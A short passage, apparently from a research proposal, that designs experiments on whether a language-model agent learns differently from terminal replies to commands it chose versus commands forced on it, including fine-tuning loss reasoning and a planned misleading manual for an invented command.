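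The test should cover training as well as reading. When the fine-tuning loss includes the terminal's replies, it depends on the probability of each token and has no term for who chose the command. The agent's surprise at a forced command could still matter a little. If it raised the probability of the correct reply from 0.01 to 0.05 before training, the push towards that reply would fall by about 4 percent, from 0.99 to 0.95. Any large discount after training would therefore need another explanation, such as the agent learning one rule for commands it picks and another for commands that seem out of character.

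Finally, some of the forced commands should be ones the agent expects to do harm, because people learned least when an instruction went against their own estimate. An agent that never chooses to run `tidy` provides no chosen runs to compare with the forced ones. The researchers could instead give the agent a misleading manual for one of the invented commands, worded mildly enough that the agent still chooses the command one time in ten.
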